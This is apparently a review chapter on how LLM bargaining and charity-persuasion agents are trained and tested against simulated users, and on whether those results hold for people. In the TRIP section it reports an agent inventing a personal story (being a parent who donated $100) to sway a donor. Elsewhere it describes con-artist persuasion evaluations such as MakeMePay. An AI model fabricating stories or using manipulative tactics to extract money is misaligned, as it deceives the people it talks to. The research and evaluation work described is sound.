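The comparison isn't quite fair, because ICL-AIF's figure covers only the one-third of its conversations that ended in a deal. Those sellers may have been the ones who would have accepted a low price from any buyer. A better comparison would include only sellers who reached a deal with both agents, which would require the conversation logs.

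ProCoT had the highest success rate of the five agents, closing slightly more deals than PPDPP without any training. However, it also paid the most per deal.

In the charity task, the successes came late. If each failure counts as ten turns, Standard's successful conversations took about 9.6 turns on average and PPDPP's about 7.5. A limit of eight turns would have eliminated most of Standard's successes, and a longer limit would probably have added more, so the 9% depends as much on the cut-off as on the agent.

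### Which users PPDPP won over

Zhang and colleagues break down PPDPP's results by the label in the user's persona. Gains are in percentage points over Standard, and the ratio per deal is again calculated by dividing their figures.

| User's label | Bargaining success | Gain | Ratio per completed deal | Charity success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 76% | +23 | 0.45 | 47% | +34 |
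| Conscientiousness | 69% | +25 | 0.39 | 39% | +33 |
| Extraversion | 74% | +16 | 0.53 | 45% | +35 |
| Agreeableness | 40% | +1 | 0.70 | 18% | +12 |
| Neuroticism | 31% | −2 | 0.65 | 12% | +2 |
| Analytical | 37% | +4 | 0.70 | 16% | +9 |
| Directive | 41% | +5 | 0.44 | 12% | −2 |
| Behavioral | 78% | +25 | 0.50 | 53% | +37 |
| Conceptual | 77% | +23 | 0.55 | 49% | +36 |

PPDPP's success rates split the user labels into two groups. With agreeable, neurotic, analytical and directive users, it closed 31–41% of bargains and persuaded 12–18% of donors. With users who had the other five labels, it closed 69–78% and persuaded 39–53%.

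Standard's scores, calculated by subtracting the gains, show that it also did worse with the first group in bargaining (33–39% against 44–58%). In the charity task it did badly with all users, scoring between 6% and 16%, and its scores with directive users were among the higher ones. So PPDPP had learned to persuade only some of these users. Zhang and colleagues blame its training with a single simulated user.

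The paper reports that PPDPP's advantage was not significant in 17.77% of cases and that it did worse than Standard in 8.88%. These percentages match 8 and 4 of the 45 cells in the paper's table, which has nine user labels and five measures, so they appear to be shares of cells rather than of users. Each conversation counts towards several cells because it is included under both the user's trait and their decision-making style. All four cells in which PPDPP did worse belong to neurotic or directive users. If the 20 combinations of trait and style are equally common, 40% of the users have at least one of those two labels.

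The table marks a change as minimal if it falls within 5% of the maximum value, so "not significant" doesn't refer to a statistical test here. The example in the text also wrongly gives PPDPP's bargaining gain with analytical users as 0.02, while the table has 0.04.

With 300 users and five traits, each trait has about 60 users. If each agent met each user once, a difference of 0.02 within a trait is about one conversation. For neurotic sellers, the margin of error on the difference between two agents would be about 17 percentage points. There may have been more conversations, because a bargaining success rate of 0.4444 can't come from 300 conversations but matches 400 out of 900. Four of the five bargaining scores fit 900, so each seller may have met each agent three times. That would reduce the margin to about 10 points at best, since three conversations with the same simulated seller aren't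 independent.

There is no good evidence that PPDPP does worse than Standard with any type of user. The evidence that it helps more with some types than others is much stronger. In the charity task, its gain over Standard was 34 points with open users and 2 with neurotic ones, a difference well beyond chance, and the other labels show the same pattern.

It is less clear what the split shows about personality. Agreeable sellers here agreed to a deal about half as often as open ones, although agreeable users should be among the easiest to deal with. When they did sell, they gave up 70% of the discount the buyer wanted, compared with 45% for open sellers. In the tests by Keluskar and colleagues, by contrast, telling GPT-4o agents to be very agreeable nearly doubled their deals.

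GPT-3.5 may play an agreeable seller as someone who chats pleasantly, lowers the price and never quite commits. But neurotic and analytical sellers also make few deals and give large discounts, so the pattern may have nothing to do with agreeableness. Until somebody checks what these simulated users typed, it's safer to treat labels like "agreeable" as names of prompts than as kinds of people.

### Does the agent change its approach?

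An agent could fail with some users because it treats everybody alike. In the two charity conversations that Zhang and colleagues print, PPDPP asks both an open user and a neurotic one whether they have heard of the charity, then appeals to the charity's credibility twice.

Two hand-picked conversations are weak evidence, so the researchers also compared whole sequences of moves. They used BERT to convert each sequence into a list of numbers, then plotted the results with t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data in two or three dimensions. For each agent, they averaged the distances between sequences it used with the same persona and, separately, between those it used with different personas. If an agent tailors its approach, the first average should be small and the second large.

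| Agent | Same persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.9 | 13.5 |
| ProCoT | 21.4 | 15.7 |
| ICL-AIF | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| GDP-MCTS | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| PPDPP | 19.4 | 17.3 |

PPDPP ranks best of the five, but t-SNE is a poor basis for the comparison because it is designed to keep close neighbours close and distorts other distances to do so. A distance of 20 on the map has no fixed meaning, and a different setting or random start could change it.

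The numbers also can't be the averages the paper describes. If an agent ignored personas, the two averages would be about equal, and any tailoring would make the second one larger. With groups of equal size and straight-line distances, the first average can be only slightly larger than the second, but for Standard it is nearly twice as large. The researchers may have used separate maps for the two columns, or measured between the centres of the groups.

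It's also unclear where some of the sequences came from. Standard never picks a move from the menu, so its replies must have been labelled afterwards, and the paper doesn't explain how.

A simpler and more convincing approach would be to count, for each persona, how often the agent used each move and what share of its conversations opened with the same three moves. These counts wouldn't show that repetition is a mistake, since one sequence might be the best for everyone. To find out, researchers would have to have the agent try other moves on the users it fails with.

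### Newer models against the same users

*A Dual-Mind Framework for Strategic and Expressive Negotiation Agent* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reused Zhang and colleagues' simulated users and tested two newer models without planners. GPT-4o-mini closed 48% of bargains and Llama 3.3 70B closed 57%, not far from Standard's 44%. In the charity task, they reached 47% and 52%, compared with Standard's 9%.

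Better models probably don't explain all of the jump in the charity task. The two models averaged more than 12 turns per charity conversation, so the limit must have been higher than ten, which gave them more time to persuade. ICL-AIF, an old method, also rose from 17% to 43% in this version of the task, with an average of 10.5 turns. But in bargaining, the scores for ProCoT, ICL-AIF and GDP-MCTS match the 2024 ones apart from rounding, so Liu and colleagues seem to have copied them. Their table therefore mixes results from different set-ups.

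Their own agent did better than any of these, with success rates of 84% in bargaining and 76% in persuasion. It uses a small model trained on both the choice of move and its wording, plus a panel of critics that sends clumsy replies back for revision. Its completed deals averaged a ratio of about 0.64, so it got better prices than PPDPP as well as more deals, though ICL-AIF averaged a higher ratio per deal, at 0.73.

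### Current models as bargainers

In the largest recent tests of bargaining, a program rather than a language model decides how the other side behaves. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance, and calculates every offer and acceptance by formula. A language model only puts the decisions into words. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations as buyer or seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal.

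The main score is the share of the available surplus that the agent wins, where the surplus is the gap between the two sides' limits. As with the sale-to-list ratio, it equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share per deal. These are some of the results where a deal was possible:

| Agent | Deals | Share per deal | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
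| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The fixed rule, which concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer, beat GPT-4o-mini. The other 12 models all closed at least 95% of possible deals, so ranking them by success rate would barely distinguish them. Doubao would come first, even though it got the lowest share per deal of the 12.

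GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both this test and Liu and colleagues', closed about half its deals in each. If that is not a coincidence, current models might close nearly all their deals with Zhang and colleagues' sellers too, and the bargaining success rate would no longer distinguish between them.

*TERMS-Bench* also gives better evidence on tailoring than the t-SNE distances do. It includes six kinds of opponent, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's offers and how much their wording reveals. The researchers grouped the models by how their prices moved during a negotiation, for example starting high and then either holding firm or conceding. Every model stayed in the same group against all six kinds of opponent.

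The models didn't benefit from clues about their opponents either. All 13 won a smaller share, by 0.01 to 0.06, when the opponent's wording gave honest clues to its stance than when it gave few. The researchers attribute this to models conceding too much to friendly opponents and reacting badly to pressure. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probability of each kind of opponent barely helped it, but telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance let it match the best strategy the researchers could compute. Neither kind of information helped GPT-4o-mini much.

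In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year and bought stock from suppliers who also bargain by formula. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, but this count leaves out the negotiations that models abandoned, about a tenth of those they opened. The score runs from 0 at the public reference price to 1 at the supplier's lowest price. Accepting the first quote earns 0.50, and the models averaged between 0.60 and 0.81. The choice of model made four times as much difference as the type of supplier.

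Although the models had a year of business in which to learn about their suppliers, 16 of the 18 overpaid when they bought the same item again from the same supplier. They overpaid, relative to their own best earlier price, by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, made the most money over the year but was average at bargaining. Claude Opus 4.7 got the best prices but finished in the middle on profit.

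These deal rates of nearly 100% came from suppliers who want to sell and whose rules let them lower their prices, so the rates don't show that current models can handle any seller. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) pitted models against each other and found something closer to ICL-AIF's trade-off. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little and won 72.6% of the surplus, but it had the lowest deal rate, 91.7%. It still lost a much smaller share of deals than ICL-AIF did.

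### Current models as persuaders

Persuasion has no price limit that a program could use to calculate the right answer, so recent tests still rely on language models to play the target. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as persuaders on simulated people whose detailed profiles they couldn't see. Each model had three rounds to change someone's opinion, help them out of a gloomy mood, or get them to do something, such as drive a friend to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the targets and scored the conversations out of 9.

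The models wrote well, with most quality scores above 7, but their average scores for actual effect were lower, ranging from 4.1 to 5.8 (GPT-5.1). On requests for help, which come closest to asking for a donation, scores ranged from 3.1 (Grok-4-fast) to 5.9 (GPT-5.1).

Persuaders' effect scores rose by 18% on average when they could see the target's profile, while an inaccurate profile made little difference. So current models can tailor an argument when they know whom they're talking to, and much of the difficulty is in working that out during the conversation. This fits the bargaining result for Claude Opus 4.7, where only the facts about the opponent helped. The simulated targets are a weak point, though. Given real debates with the last reply removed, they were only modestly better than chance at reproducing whether the real person had been persuaded.

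A target that starts neutral hides differences between persuaders, and one that almost never yields can hide them too. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested three models of different strength as persuaders. When the target had no opinion, only 6.3 percentage points separated the strongest persuader from the weakest. Argument quality mattered more when the target already held a position, but three stubborn models gave way only 6–27% of the time, regardless of the persuader.

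AI companies have run tests like these to look for dangerous abilities. In MakeMePay, which OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been given $100 in the game and told to use it rationally. In 1,000 conversations, GPT-4.5 got a payment 57% of the time, more often than any other model in the comparison. But deep research, OpenAI's research agent, took the most money, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 had settled on asking for very little, with messages such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." This strategy would also score well on a charity test that stops at the first yes.

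The target's instructions matter at least as much in Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, an open version for a UK government testing toolkit, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' protocol. The test offers three targets: the default is cautious and rational, a guarded one expects deception and is told not to give money for any reason, and a generous one wants to give its money away as soon as possible. Because the targets differ so much, a score means little without the name of the target. The toolkit also has an option that lets either side leave the conversation, which Zhang and colleagues' users can't do, but it is off by default. The test runs only 20 conversations by default, so a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

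OpenAI already had doubts about such tests when it published the GPT-4.5 results, writing that real persuasion risks also depend on personalisation, scale and repeated contact. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's framework for tracking severe risks. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

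A model can also score low because it refuses to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models attempt to persuade someone of something harmful, whether or not they succeed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Models are unlikely to refuse often when told to ask for a donation to Save the Children, but they might when told to play a con artist. A con artist test should report refusals separately from failed attempts, because a model that refuses the role may still be a very good persuader.

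## Training an agent against many kinds of user

Zhang and colleagues think existing agents are flawed because they ignore whom they are talking to and practise on a single simulated user. They designed their own planner, TRIP (Tailored Strategic Planning), to correct both faults, so its results are also evidence of whether that diagnosis is right.

### How TRIP chooses a move

Before each of TRIP's turns, GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and writes down what the user seems to want and will probably do next. For the seller of the $285 road bike, it might guess that she would accept about $200 and is about to ask for the buyer's best offer. Zhang and colleagues call this step theory of mind, psychologists' term for working out what other people think and want. A small BERT planner like PPDPP's uses the guesses and the conversation to pick one of the fixed moves, which a language model puts into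 words. Training adjusts only the planner, so it can change how much the planner relies on the guesses but not how accurate they are.

When the neurotic persuadee says that other people are richer, TRIP asks how much the persuadee spends each day on extras like coffee. When the persuadee mentions their children, the planner selects a personal story, and the agent replies that it is a parent too and has given $100. This reply suits the persuadee better than PPDPP's assurance about the charity's finances, but the story is invented.

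TRIP's tailoring to the open persuadee mostly changes the strategy's label. When the user doubts that a donation would reach the right place, PPDPP's planner selects an appeal to credibility, while TRIP's selects an appeal to emotion. But the sentence TRIP sends describes a highly reputable charity with a history of over 100 years, which is effectively an appeal to credibility.

### Practising on 40 users

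The planner first learns to imitate the moves people made in the two human datasets. It then holds 1,000 practice conversations with 40 simulated users, an average of 25 each.

The planner receives a reward of 1 for a donation, the sale-to-list ratio for a deal, and −1 for failure, and it loses 0.1 every turn. If the last turn counts too, a donation in round six gives a total of 0.4, while ten rounds without one give −2. In bargaining, each extra round lowers the total unless it raises the ratio by at least 0.1, which is $14.30 on the road bike. Even paying the full asking price scores far better than failing, so the planner has a strong incentive to close a deal.

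Zhang and colleagues train the planner with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. After each conversation, it updates the planner's parameters θ for every move the planner made:

θ ← θ + α *R*ₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability the planner gave move *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, *R*ₜ is the total reward from turn *t* to the end, and α sets the step size. The gradient, ∇, points in the direction that makes the move more likely, so the update reinforces the move if the total reward is positive and discourages it if the total is negative. The paper prints a minus sign in place of the plus, which would teach the planner to avoid moves that had worked. This is presumably a misprint, given how well TRIP did.

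### Which part did the work

TRIP closed 69% of bargains and persuaded 55% of potential donors, compared with 59% and 32% for PPDPP. Its completed deals averaged a ratio of 0.59, or about $200 for the road bike, while PPDPP's averaged 0.54. So TRIP's larger gain was in how many users agreed, especially in the charity task. TRIP also did better than PPDPP in a small trial with people.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TRIP without the guesses, with fewer practice users, or with both changes, to separate the effects of the two ideas. PPDPP can stand in for the version with both changes, though its training may have differed in other ways. The last column is again the sale-to-list ratio divided by the success rate.

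| Practice users | Guesses about the user | Charity success | Bargaining success | Ratio per completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PPDPP) | No | 32.3% | 58.6% | 0.54 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0% | 57.7% | 0.61 |
| 10 | No | 47.0% | 63.8% | 0.56 |
| 10 | Yes | 47.3% | 67.0% | 0.53 |
| 40 | No | 51.3% | 69.9% | 0.56 |
| 40 (TRIP) | Yes | 55.3% | 68.9% | 0.59 |

In the charity task, increasing the number of practice users from one to 40 raised success from 44% to 55% when the planner had the guesses. Adding the guesses to a planner trained with 40 practice users raised success from 51% to 55%. With 300 test conversations per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about eight points, so the gain from varied practice is probably real, but the gain from the guesses could be due to chance.

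The paper's text says that the guesses raised the success rate on the charity task from 0.32 to 0.44, in a comparison of TRIP with and without them. But 0.32 is the figure for PPDPP, and 0.44 is for the version of TRIP with one practice user. These figures do suggest that guessing helps a planner with narrow experience. With ten practice users, though, the guesses added only one successful conversation.

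In bargaining, training against more simulated users led to more deals at similar prices. Adding the agent's guesses about the seller led to better prices in two of the three comparisons and worse prices in the third. Success fell from 69.9% to 68.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent that models the seller closely may pursue its own benefit so hard that the seller loses interest, but the drop is too small to need an explanation.

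Training with varied users also slows learning at first. The versions without guesses that practised on 10 or 40 users learned more slowly than PPDPP for about 400 conversations, then overtook it. In bargaining, PPDPP began to get worse after about 600 conversations, so more practice with the same user wouldn't have helped it catch up.

### The test users were familiar

TRIP was trained on the same kinds of user that it was tested on. The 40 training users cover the same 20 combinations of trait and decision-making style as the 300 test users and have the same resisting strategies, and GPT-3.5 plays both groups. The check for success is also the same, so during training TRIP was rewarded when a simulated donor said they would be interested in donating. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether any of the 40 user descriptions reappear among the 300.

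PPDPP, the only other agent in the comparison with a trained planner, had none of this preparation. TRIP's advantage could come from learning to adapt to people, or from learning what works on GPT-3.5 when this particular prompt tells it to play a reluctant donor. In the second case, the planner might rely on a few moves that the simulator happens to reward.

Some of TRIP's gain from practising on many users may have come from those users being harder to persuade, rather than more varied. The one-user version practised on a user with no persona, which may have been easier to persuade. Training another version on one stubborn persona for all 1,000 conversations would separate the effect of tougher users from the effect of variety.

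The planner trained with ten practice users comes closest to being tested on unfamiliar ones. Ten users can cover at most half of the 20 combinations, so at least ten combinations were new to this planner in the test. Zhang and colleagues report only its overall score. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar combinations separately would show whether its skill carried over, and would need no new conversations.

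### What a fair test would require

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models played the users. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes a 2005 proposal by Schatzmann and colleagues to address it by training a separate system on each of several simulators and testing every system on all of them. When *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) did this with six simulators, each system usually did best with the simulator it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues cite that study as a reason to train on varied users but don't follow its advice to test on several simulators.

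A first step is to test the agent on users it did not meet in training. *DiPS* (2026) trains an agent to persuade residents to leave during a simulated fire, then tests it on residents who were not in the training set and who behave differently. A stricter test for TRIP would leave whole traits out of training, for example by training without neurotic users and then testing on them. The test should also include users played by a different language model from a differently worded prompt, since GPT-3.5's characters may all share the same weaknesses.

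The rival agents need equal preparation too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised on. These users ranged from a language model with a simple role-playing prompt to one trained on real people's messages to chatbots. The table gives the assistants' scores out of 100 with two test users. The second test user was trained on a separate set of human conversations, and none of the assistants had practised on it.

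| Practice user | Tested with the simple role-player | Tested with the unfamiliar user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Simple role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with varied personas | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Model trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 |

With the simple role-player, the three trained assistants were almost tied. With the unfamiliar user, their scores differed by up to ten points. Practising with varied personas, the nearest equivalent to TRIP's practice users, closed less than half of that gap. Suh and colleagues also had 283 people compare assistants on writing tasks. The assistant that had practised on the simple role-player did no better than the untrained one (a 51% win rate), while the one that had practised on the model of human messages won 58% of the time. These people wanted help, so the numbers may not carry over to bargaining or fundraising, but the same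 study design would work for those tasks.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that also held the training method fixed. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with a purpose-built simulator, then tested both on eight kinds of task with nine user models that neither agent had encountered in training. The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. The advantage is much harder to attribute to knowledge of one simulator's habits because it held across nine unfamiliar users.

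### Inferring a type of user

He, Liao and colleagues thought TRIP's open-ended guesses were too unreliable, so their planner, UDP (User-Tailored Dialogue Policy Planning), replaces them with small trained models.

1. A profiler decides which of their 16 donor personas the user resembles most. It is a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by gradually removing noise. It starts from pure noise and takes 100 cleaning steps after each of the user's messages, so its picture of the user should sharpen over ten turns.
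2. A second model predicts how that type of user would react to each available move. It is based on a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed. Here the path runs from a neutral starting point, *z*₀, to a point that represents the persona, *z*_T. At turn *t* of *T*, its average position is (1 − *t*/*T*)*z*₀ + (*t*/*T*)*z*_T and its variance is *t*(*T* − *t*)/*T*, so the prediction is least certain midway. The model then shifts the prediction according to the move under consideration.
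3. The planner weighs the conversation, the persona and the predicted reactions, and picks a move.

He, Liao and colleagues train all three parts on 800 simulated conversations, then improve the planner by reinforcement learning, with extra practice on difficult personas. (Here, too, the printed formula has its signs the wrong way round. It makes a persona more likely to come up after a success.)

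UDP persuaded 59.8% of the simulated donors. ProCoT, a prompt that needs no training, persuaded 54.3%, TRIP 49.5% and PPDPP 46.3%. TRIP's lead over PPDPP shrank from 23 points in its own test to 3 in this one, and it fell behind ProCoT. Both changes are consistent with TRIP having partly learned the habits of its original test users. But other things changed too, including the language model, the personas and the question that decides success, and the paper doesn't make clear which users this copy of TRIP was trained on.

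User modelling seems to matter more in UDP than in TRIP. UDP's success rate fell to 52.5% without the predicted reactions, and to 50.0% without the profiler as well. UDP did 25 points better than TRIP with well-off donors and 20 points better with "rejective" ones, but slightly worse with emotional donors and those short of money.

He, Liao and colleagues also measured tailoring more directly than Zhang and colleagues had, by comparing how often each agent used each move. Their measure is 0 when two sets of moves have identical proportions, and for an agent that adapts, it should be higher between users with different personas than between users with the same persona. UDP averaged 0.19 for different personas and 0.05 for the same persona. TRIP averaged 0.03 and 0.08, so by this measure it wasn't adapting to these personas at all, although it had ranked as the most adaptive agent on Zhang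 and colleagues' t-SNE distances.

UDP's own test users overlap with its training users even more than TRIP's do. The training and test donors have different written profiles but the same 16 personas, and the profiler can only assign one of those 16. It would have to assign the nearest one to a donor who distrusts large charities but gives generously to local ones.

Other planners avoid a fixed list of user types. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) has the persuader think of possible objections to its claim, and trains a separate module to predict how much the other side agrees with each one. This small persuader outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o, when several different models played the person being persuaded. Predicting specific objections is probably more useful than predicting a personality, because the agent then knows what to answer.

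In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) instead estimate 81 numbers describing the user's personality after every exchange. They trained the estimator using questionnaires filled in by participants in the original charity study. Versions of the agent with these estimates generally earned higher rewards, but the rewards were predicted by a model that, on human conversations, explained only about 16% of the variation in donations and 1% of the variation in whether people agreed to donate. Higher predicted rewards are therefore poor evidence that the agent became more persuasive.

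### Rehearsing with a copy of the user

*UP-NRPA* uses no training and instead searches for good moves by simulating conversations. It builds on the method in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which one language model plays both sides.

The search gives each move *a* a weight, *w*(*a*), and picks moves with probability *P*(*a*) = e^*w*(*a*) / Σ e^*w*. It plays a conversation to the end, scores it, and repeats, keeping the best one so far. After each attempt, it adds α(1 − *P*) to the weight of each move in the best conversation and subtracts α*P* from the weight of every alternative. With ten equally likely moves and α = 1, one update raises the chosen move's probability from 10% to about 23%, so the search soon concentrates on moves that worked. A two-level version runs this search several times and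 learns from the best results.

*UP-NRPA* adds a portrait of the user, built from the same traits and decision-making styles as Zhang and colleagues' personas, and gives it to the simulated user in these rehearsals. With GPT-4o mini and the two-level search, it reached a deal in 97.9% of bargaining conversations and a donation in 100% of charity conversations. Its average sale-to-list ratio was 0.91. With the same model, the earlier method, which used no portraits, reached a deal in every bargaining conversation but averaged a ratio of 0.64.

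These scores don't show that the agent can work out what a user is like from the conversation, which TRIP and UDP have to do. *UP-NRPA* starts with a description of the user and can practice on a copy of that user, which an agent phoning a stranger for a donation wouldn't have.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The published procedure returns the best score and sequence of moves that the search found, without then testing those moves on a new user. If the reported success rates come from those searches, they describe the best of many attempts. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Consistent with this, the one-level search succeeded in 72% of bargaining conversations with 5 attempts and 91% with 20.

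The comparison with other planners is also unreliable. Most of the charity scores that *UP-NRPA* lists for them, including TRIP's 49.5%, match those in He, Liao and colleagues' table, where the donors had different personas. A fair comparison would test every planner on the same users, make *UP-NRPA* infer each user's portrait from the conversation, and score one final conversation with a user played by a different language model.

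## Do results against simulated users hold for people?

After their tests in simulation, Zhang and colleagues hired 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to try TRIP, PPDPP and the plain agent. The workers bargained with the agents and heard their appeals for donations, in 50 conversations per agent. TRIP did best again. But PPDPP, which had beaten the plain agent on every measure with simulated users, didn't consistently beat it with people. In bargaining, for example, PPDPP closed more deals but took more rounds.

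With 50 conversations per agent, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates is about 20 percentage points. If the conversations were split evenly between two tasks, the margin for each task would be about 28 points. PPDPP's lead over the plain agent in simulated bargaining was 14 points, so a trial of this size could easily miss it.

A simulator can also be accurate in some ways but not others. It may predict how often an agent will succeed with people, which matters when deciding whether to use the agent. It may get that rate wrong but still rank several agents correctly, which is enough for choosing between them. Or it may reveal the mistakes an agent will make with people, which developers need to know. High ratings for naturalness, like those for Zhang and colleagues' simulators, don't guarantee that a simulator will do any of these things.

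### How often agents succeed

Yang and colleagues made a wider comparison on the same two tasks. They ran eight agents against 200 simulated users per task, with the same personality traits and decision-making styles as in the 2024 protocol, and also had five people talk to every agent. Five of the agents are familiar from the earlier tests (GDP-Zero is another name for GDP-MCTS). The other three are:

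- **Proactive**, which picks a move from the menu as ProCoT does, but without reasoning about the conversation first.
- **PRINCIPLES**, which practises in simulation and writes itself rules about what to do in a given situation and what to avoid.
- **METRO**, their own agent, which learns from transcripts of people. It groups similar moments in the transcripts, records which sequences of moves led from each to success, and looks up the closest moment before it replies.

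The table gives success rates in percent, followed by the sale-to-list ratio.

| Agent | Donations, simulated | Donations, people | Deals, simulated | Deals, people | Ratio, simulated | Ratio, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 28.3 | 0.154 | 0.285 |
| Proactive | 66.0 | 40.0 | 17.0 | 28.3 | 0.116 | 0.198 |
| ProCoT | 68.0 | 53.3 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 0.186 | 0.282 |
| ICL-AIF | 61.5 | 58.3 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 0.231 | 0.348 |
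| GDP-Zero | 66.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 0.125 | 0.377 |
| PPDPP | 73.0 | 63.3 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 0.150 | 0.215 |
| PRINCIPLES | 77.0 | 60.0 | 48.5 | 46.7 | 0.149 | 0.389 |
| METRO | 78.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 48.3 | 0.189 | 0.411 |

The plain agent persuaded 62% of the simulated donors but only 33% of the people. All eight agents persuaded an average of 69% of simulated donors and 54% of people. In bargaining, the average was slightly higher with people (39%) than with simulated sellers (35%).

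A lenient check doesn't explain the high charity scores. Yang and colleagues ask their judge model five times whether the donor has rejected the appeal, is neutral, is positive or has donated. A "positive" answer adds almost nothing to the score, so an appeal passes the check only if at least three of the five answers are "has donated".

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the plain agent persuaded only 9% of simulated donors. The figure for people, 33%, falls between that and the other simulation's 62%. Someone with only the simulated results could not have known which was closer to the figure for people.

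The size of an improvement with simulated users didn't match its size with people either. METRO led the plain agent by 16 points with simulated donors and 33 with people. In bargaining, it led by 39 points with simulated sellers and 20 with people.

Two larger studies measured agents' success rates in customer service, where the user wants the agent's help. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent books flights or handles shop orders and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than it did with people.

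Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave lower figures. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models failing to follow their instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulator can therefore make a test harder just by failing to follow its instructions.

*Lost in Simulation* covered fewer tasks but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With people in the United States as the customers, the success rate was 45.2%.

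An overall difference of five points can hide larger errors that cancel out. To detect these, the researchers compared success rates within each level of difficulty and averaged the gaps:

gap = Σ *w*ᵢ |*p*ᵢ(people) − *p*ᵢ(simulated)|

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of people's conversations at difficulty level *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the success rate at that level. For people in the United States, the gap was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

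Some of that gap is probably chance. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent could likely have completed some of the "0%" tasks with more attempts. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level.

Zhou and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty, the average success rate across all their simulators. They also had three separate groups of people do every task, which shows how much people differ from each other. The gap between groups of people was about 8 points, while the gap between people and the general-purpose models in the main comparison ranged from about 10 points (GPT-4o) to 17 (GPT-5.1). The best simulators therefore predicted success at each level of difficulty only slightly less well than another group of people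 would have.

### Which agent does better

A rank correlation compares how the agents rank with simulators to how they rank with people. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlations below come from a separate calculation using the published scores in Yang and colleagues' paper, which doesn't report them.

| Measure | Rank correlation, eight agents |
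|---|---|
| Deals closed | 0.93 |
| Average turns, bargaining | 0.86 |
| Donations | 0.72 |
| Sale-to-list ratio | 0.33 |
| Average turns, charity | 0.17 |
| Sale-to-list ratio per completed deal | −0.05 |

The simulators were good at predicting which agents would close more deals, fairly good at predicting donations, and bad at predicting prices. But with only eight agents, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the correlation for donations falls just short of that.

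The human scores are also rough. Nearly all the success rates are multiples of 1/60, so each agent apparently had 60 conversations per task, 12 with each of the five people. The four best bargainers closed 27, 27, 28 and 29 deals, so one or two different outcomes would have changed their order. The people were volunteers from the authors' research group and their colleagues, who had academic papers as background reading. Each held 192 conversations, so by the end they must have known the agents' habits well.

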